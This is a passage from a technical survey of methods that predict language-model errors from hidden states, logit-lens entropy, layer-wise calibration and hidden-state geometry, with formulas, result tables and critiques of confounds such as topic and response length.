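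The hidden state helped most with confident errors. When Liang and colleagues kept only the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a high top probability, every probe got worse, but the gaps between probes widened on open-ended questions. This is encouraging because entropy misses these errors, but they ran this analysis only on the one model with a clear gap.

### Strongly and weakly read directions

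One explanation for the gap would be that information about errors sits in directions that W_U barely responds to. Liang and colleagues tested this with the singular value decomposition of W_U. If the columns of V_r are the r directions with the largest singular values, the last token's hidden state splits into

h_top = V_r V_rᵀ h
h_tail = h − h_top

A probe on h_tail alone reached a high AUROC, but a probe on the whole hidden state was barely better than a probe on h_top. So h_tail, the weakly read part, predicts errors but adds almost nothing to what h_top, the strongly read part, already contains.

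We would expect this result if the tail contained a copy of the signal. Suppose the first and third components of the hidden state both equal 3 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. In the three-token example, W_U gives zero weight to the third component, yet a probe on either component would predict errors perfectly. Entropy neurons could produce such copies, since they write into the tail in response to conditions that other components also represent. The same number of random directions might well predict errors too, because hidden states often spread one piece of information over many dimensions.

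If the tail adds almost nothing, the hidden state's advantage over the token probabilities must come mostly from directions that do change the logits. The token probabilities then reflect the signal, but in a form that a probe trained on them fails to use.

### Topic and difficulty

A hidden state encodes the question's topic, and some topics are harder than others, so a probe can predict errors from the topic without detecting any sign that the model is unsure. In Kazei's results, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of well-known questions, 33.3% of obscure ones, and 19.5% of those about events after its training data ended. If refusals count as incorrect, these results imply an AUROC of 0.68 for a score based only on a question's category, with no information about the model's computation.

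Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that don't use hidden states. One uses the words of the question, another uses simple numeric features of the text, and two more add the subject area and the expected difficulty. The hidden-state probe was a linear classifier on the last token of the prompt, so the length of the answer couldn't influence it. For predicting correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B, it beat the best of these baselines by only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. On obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences are within the variation between repeated splits of the data, and even a useless probe would tend to score slightly higher than the best baseline, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but only the best of four baselines.

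Some probes did outperform the baselines. The probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer beat them by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. On samples of PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points.

Llama's correctness probe was also the only one that worked on other datasets. When Kazei moved it between datasets without retraining, it kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while the performance of the Qwen and Gemma probes collapsed. Kazei points out that one stage of Llama 3's training taught it to refuse questions that it answered confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Such training could plausibly create a general signal for "I don't know this",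 but results from one model aren't enough to establish that.

The same doubt applies to the gap at W_U. The hidden state contains much more information about a question's subject than entropy does, so a probe on the hidden state may do better simply by recognizing hard topics. Adding the question's words to the inputs of the probe on token probabilities would show how much of the gap remains.

### Entropy at every layer

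Applying the logit lens to each layer gives one entropy per layer. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) calls this sequence an entropy profile, and averages or joins the profiles of all the tokens in a response. In the three-token example, a hidden state that goes from (2, 3, 0) to (3, 1, 0) has the profile 1.03, 0.72, while one that stays at (3, 1, 0) has the profile 0.72, 0.72. The final entropy is the same, but in the first case the top token changes from "Rome" to "Paris" in the last layer. If such late changes are more common before errors, the profile can help predict those errors.

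*Entropy-Lens* interprets an entropy profile as the model expanding and pruning its set of possible continuations. That interpretation depends on the lens, because high entropy in an early layer can also mean that W_U doesn't suit the hidden state, in which case the model has no corresponding broad set of candidates. A classifier can still use the profile, since the entropies only have to differ between right and wrong answers.

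*TriLens* (2026) uses the same idea to detect hallucinations. It computes three entropies per layer, for the hidden state, the output of the attention heads and the output of the MLP. It applies the final normalization to each vector separately, so the entropies don't show how much each vector contributed.

*LLM Microscope* tested how well readings from all the layers predict errors. For every layer and token it recorded the entropy, the rank and log probability of the token that the model eventually output, and whether that token belonged to the smallest set covering a given share of the probability. Random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, then learned from labelled answers to predict correctness. The table gives their AUROC, along with the results of asking the model how confident it is in its answer and of training on the raw hidden state of the best layer:

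| Model | TriviaQA: stated confidence | TriviaQA: logit lens | TriviaQA: hidden state | MMLU: stated confidence | MMLU: logit lens | MMLU: hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.647 | 0.590 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.512 | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.501 | 0.771 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.647 | 0.560 | 0.767 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.557 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
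| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.562 | 0.939 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.687 | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.629 | 0.711 | 0.733 |

The logit-lens features outperform raw hidden states in eleven of the twelve cases. *LLM Microscope* says that raw hidden states do nearly as well, which is roughly true of accuracy for some models but not of AUROC. The comparison is also uneven, because the lens features cover all layers and tokens, while the hidden state comes from one layer at the first output token. Decision trees also split on one component at a time, so unlike the linear probes in other studies, they are poorly suited to a signal spread across thousands of components.

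Earlier layers probably add something to the final one in combination, but no single earlier layer seems to contain a much better signal than the output. In all six models, classifiers that used every layer except the last had a higher AUROC than classifiers that used only the last, but they also had dozens of times as many features. When *LLM Microscope* trained a classifier on one layer at a time, earlier layers did about as well as later ones, and the final layer's entropy and log probability were the most important features overall.

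For the three Llama models, translating the hidden states first with a tuned lens gave an AUROC 0.001 to 0.028 lower than using the logit lens. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens to track the probability of the final top token across layers, in 5 models and 12 datasets, and found that the paths for certain and uncertain outputs were largely aligned. This counts against the idea that uncertain predictions form in a visibly different way. It is compatible with the results of *LLM Microscope*, because paths that are similar on average can still differ in ways that a classifier with many features can use.

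*LLM Microscope* trained and tested a separate classifier on each dataset, so it did not directly test transfer between datasets. One of its measures compares the lens distributions before and after each MLP, on the theory that MLPs change the prediction more when the model draws on stored knowledge. This measure had an AUROC of 0.715 to 0.768 on TriviaQA but only 0.537 to 0.555 on MMLU. A signal that works for open questions may thus be almost useless for multiple choice, even with a classifier trained on multiple-choice data.

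### Calibration from layer to layer

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to follow calibration through the network. One can measure calibration at a layer with the expected calibration error, which sorts n answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Joshi and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice tests changes with depth, with a correction phase in the upper layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) extends the approach to language models that judge whether news articles rewritten in another style are fake.

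An early layer can have a low calibration error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. With four options, a lens that gives each one 25% and is right a quarter of the time has an error of zero. If a middle layer's top option is right 70% of the time but the lens gives it a probability of only 40%, the error rises to 30 points even though the predictions have improved. The last layers can remove this error by widening the gaps between the logits. Part of the correction could come from the lens itself, because it suits the last layer best. Fitting a temperature for each layer would separate a problem with the scale of the logits from a change in which answers the model is confident about.

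Joshi and colleagues also found that moving the hidden state along a particular direction changes the model's calibration. This is evidence that the model's confidence depends on more than its last-layer neurons. But calibration can improve without any information about which answers are wrong, since applying a single temperature to every answer can improve it.

A direction that predicts correctness would be more useful. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) looks for one by training probes on labelled answers, then shifts the model's activations towards correctness as the model runs. This improved accuracy and calibration in all three models tested. Probes that combined three to five layers found no meaningful additional signal, which suggests that one well-chosen layer is enough for this task.

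Labels based on a single answer add noise to such probes, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time is labeled "right" or "wrong" by chance. To reduce this noise, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) asks each question 50 times and trains linear probes to predict the share of correct answers.

### Directions for words of doubt

*U-Space* needs no labelled answers. It starts from words that express doubt or certainty and uses the Jacobian lens, which gives every token a direction at every layer, to look for the same ideas in the hidden state. The construction has four steps:

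1. Take published lists of words for uncertainty and certainty, drop those that need several tokens, and sort the rest into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
2. Compute each word's lens vector at the chosen layer and scale it to length one.
3. In each category, average the vectors for doubt and the vectors for certainty, rescale both averages to length one, and subtract: b_c = norm(μ_c⁺ − μ_c⁻), where norm here means scaling to length one. The subtraction removes what the two groups of words have in common.
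4. Put the four results into the columns of a matrix B and make them perpendicular with U = B (BᵀB)^(−1/2). Without this step, overlapping directions would count the same content several times.

The projection of a hidden state h is then α = Uᵀ h/|h|, with one number for each category. To turn the four numbers into a score, *U-Space* rescales α to length 2 (the square root of the number of categories), applies the function softplus(a) = ln(1 + eᵃ) to each component, and takes the length of the result:

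A = |softplus(2 α/|α|)|

Softplus keeps positive values nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, so strong certainty in one category can't cancel doubt in another. These are the scores for four simple cases:

| Projection | A |
|---|---|
| All four categories equally positive | 2.63 |
| One positive, the others zero | 2.44 |
| One negative, the others zero | 1.21 |
| All four equally negative | 0.63 |

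The score can't fall outside this range, and it doesn't depend on the overall size of the projections. A hidden state with projections of 0.001 in every category gets the same 2.63 as one with projections of 0.1, although the first is barely related to doubt.

*U-Space* takes this score once, at the marker that ends the model's written-out reasoning, in a layer two thirds of the way through the network. It then multiplies the score by the average entropy of the tokens in the reasoning:

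S = A · (1/T) Σ_t H_t

Entropy complements A, which covers doubt that the model could express in words, by measuring the spread of the model's actual predictions. It suits sequences because the entropy of a whole text equals the sum of the expected entropies of its tokens, and dividing by T stops the total from growing with length. Multiplying the two parts avoids having to choose a weight for each, since rescaling either one leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

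### What length contributes

*U-Space* tested its method on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, using 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The method's average AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.686 for the number of tokens in the response, 0.673 for entropy and 0.533 for top probability.

Response length predicts errors because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. Any score that grows with length will therefore predict errors too, whatever else it measures. For example, if every token had an entropy of 0.3 nats on every question, the total would be 300 nats for a 1,000-token response and 600 for a 2,000-token one, so it would rank responses purely by length. Length may be enough for someone who only wants to flag errors, but a more elaborate method should then have to predict errors better than length does.

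*U-Space* therefore also sorts the responses of each model on each dataset into ten groups of similar length, computes the AUROC within each group, and averages. TokUR, a method that runs the model five times, lost 9.4 points this way, while *U-Space* lost 1.8. These are the length-matched results:

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
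| Top probability | 0.496 | 0.503 | 0.576 |
| Average entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| A alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| A × entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |
| Best competing method | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.636 |

The combined score beats plain entropy by 2.1 to 5.7 points. The gain is modest but appears in all three models, and the combined score also beats both of its parts each time, so the hidden state seems to add information. It is less certain that this information is specifically about doubt. Repeating the construction with unrelated word pairs would show how well four arbitrary directions, measured at the same marker, perform.

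Other evidence supports the intended meaning of the directions. *U-Space* compared hidden states from pairs of prompts that differed in a property such as ambiguity but didn't name it. The Jacobian lens decoded the difference as words such as "ambiguous", and it did similarly well for the other categories. Pushing hidden states along the directions also made models hesitate on simple questions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because lens vectors promote the words they correspond to.

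*U-Space* reports that its score transfers to new data more reliably than trained detectors, as one would expect of a method that is not fitted to a particular dataset's labels.

### The spread of a response's hidden states

*Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* also multiplies a token-based score by one from the hidden states, again without labels. Its geometry is not that of W_U, which plays no part in the hidden-state score. The method measures how widely the hidden states of a response's T tokens spread out. For each layer, it puts them in the rows of a matrix H, forms all their dot products, and computes

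K = H Hᵀ
S₂ = −ln (Σ_ij K_ij² / (Σ_i K_ii)²)

Two identical hidden states (3, 1, 0) fill K with tens, so S₂ = −ln(400/400) = 0. If the second is (−1, 3, 0), which is perpendicular and equally long, the off-diagonal entries are zero and S₂ = −ln(200/400) = 0.69. The idea is that a model that recalls a fact moves in a consistent direction, while one that makes up an answer drifts. The method divides S₂ by 1 + ln T, averages over the layers to get S̃, and combines it with a score R for the response's most uncertain tokens, which includes their entropy:

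GLU = (1 + S̃) R

Dividing by 1 + ln T keeps S̃ below 1, but S̃ still depends on the length T. If the hidden states spread evenly over eight directions, S₂ is 2.08 at any length, but S̃ is 0.52 for 20 tokens and 0.33 for 200.

Over three models and six datasets, R had an average AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.655 for average log probability. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry, because R differs from average log probability in other ways too. The paper compares many variants of both factors, but none without the geometric factor.

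The paper argues that geometry identifies answers that are confident but wrong. The formula limits this effect because 1 + S̃ can at most double the token score. An answer with R = 0.1 can reach at most 0.2, so it still ranks as safer than one with R = 0.3 and no spread.

Results also vary greatly between datasets. On TriviaQA the AUROC was between 0.817 and 0.834 for all three models. On LongForm, a set of long writing tasks, it was 0.654 for Fanar, an Arabic–English model, 0.496 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.358 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's value is well below 0.5, which means its acceptable responses tended to have higher uncertainty scores than its unacceptable ones.
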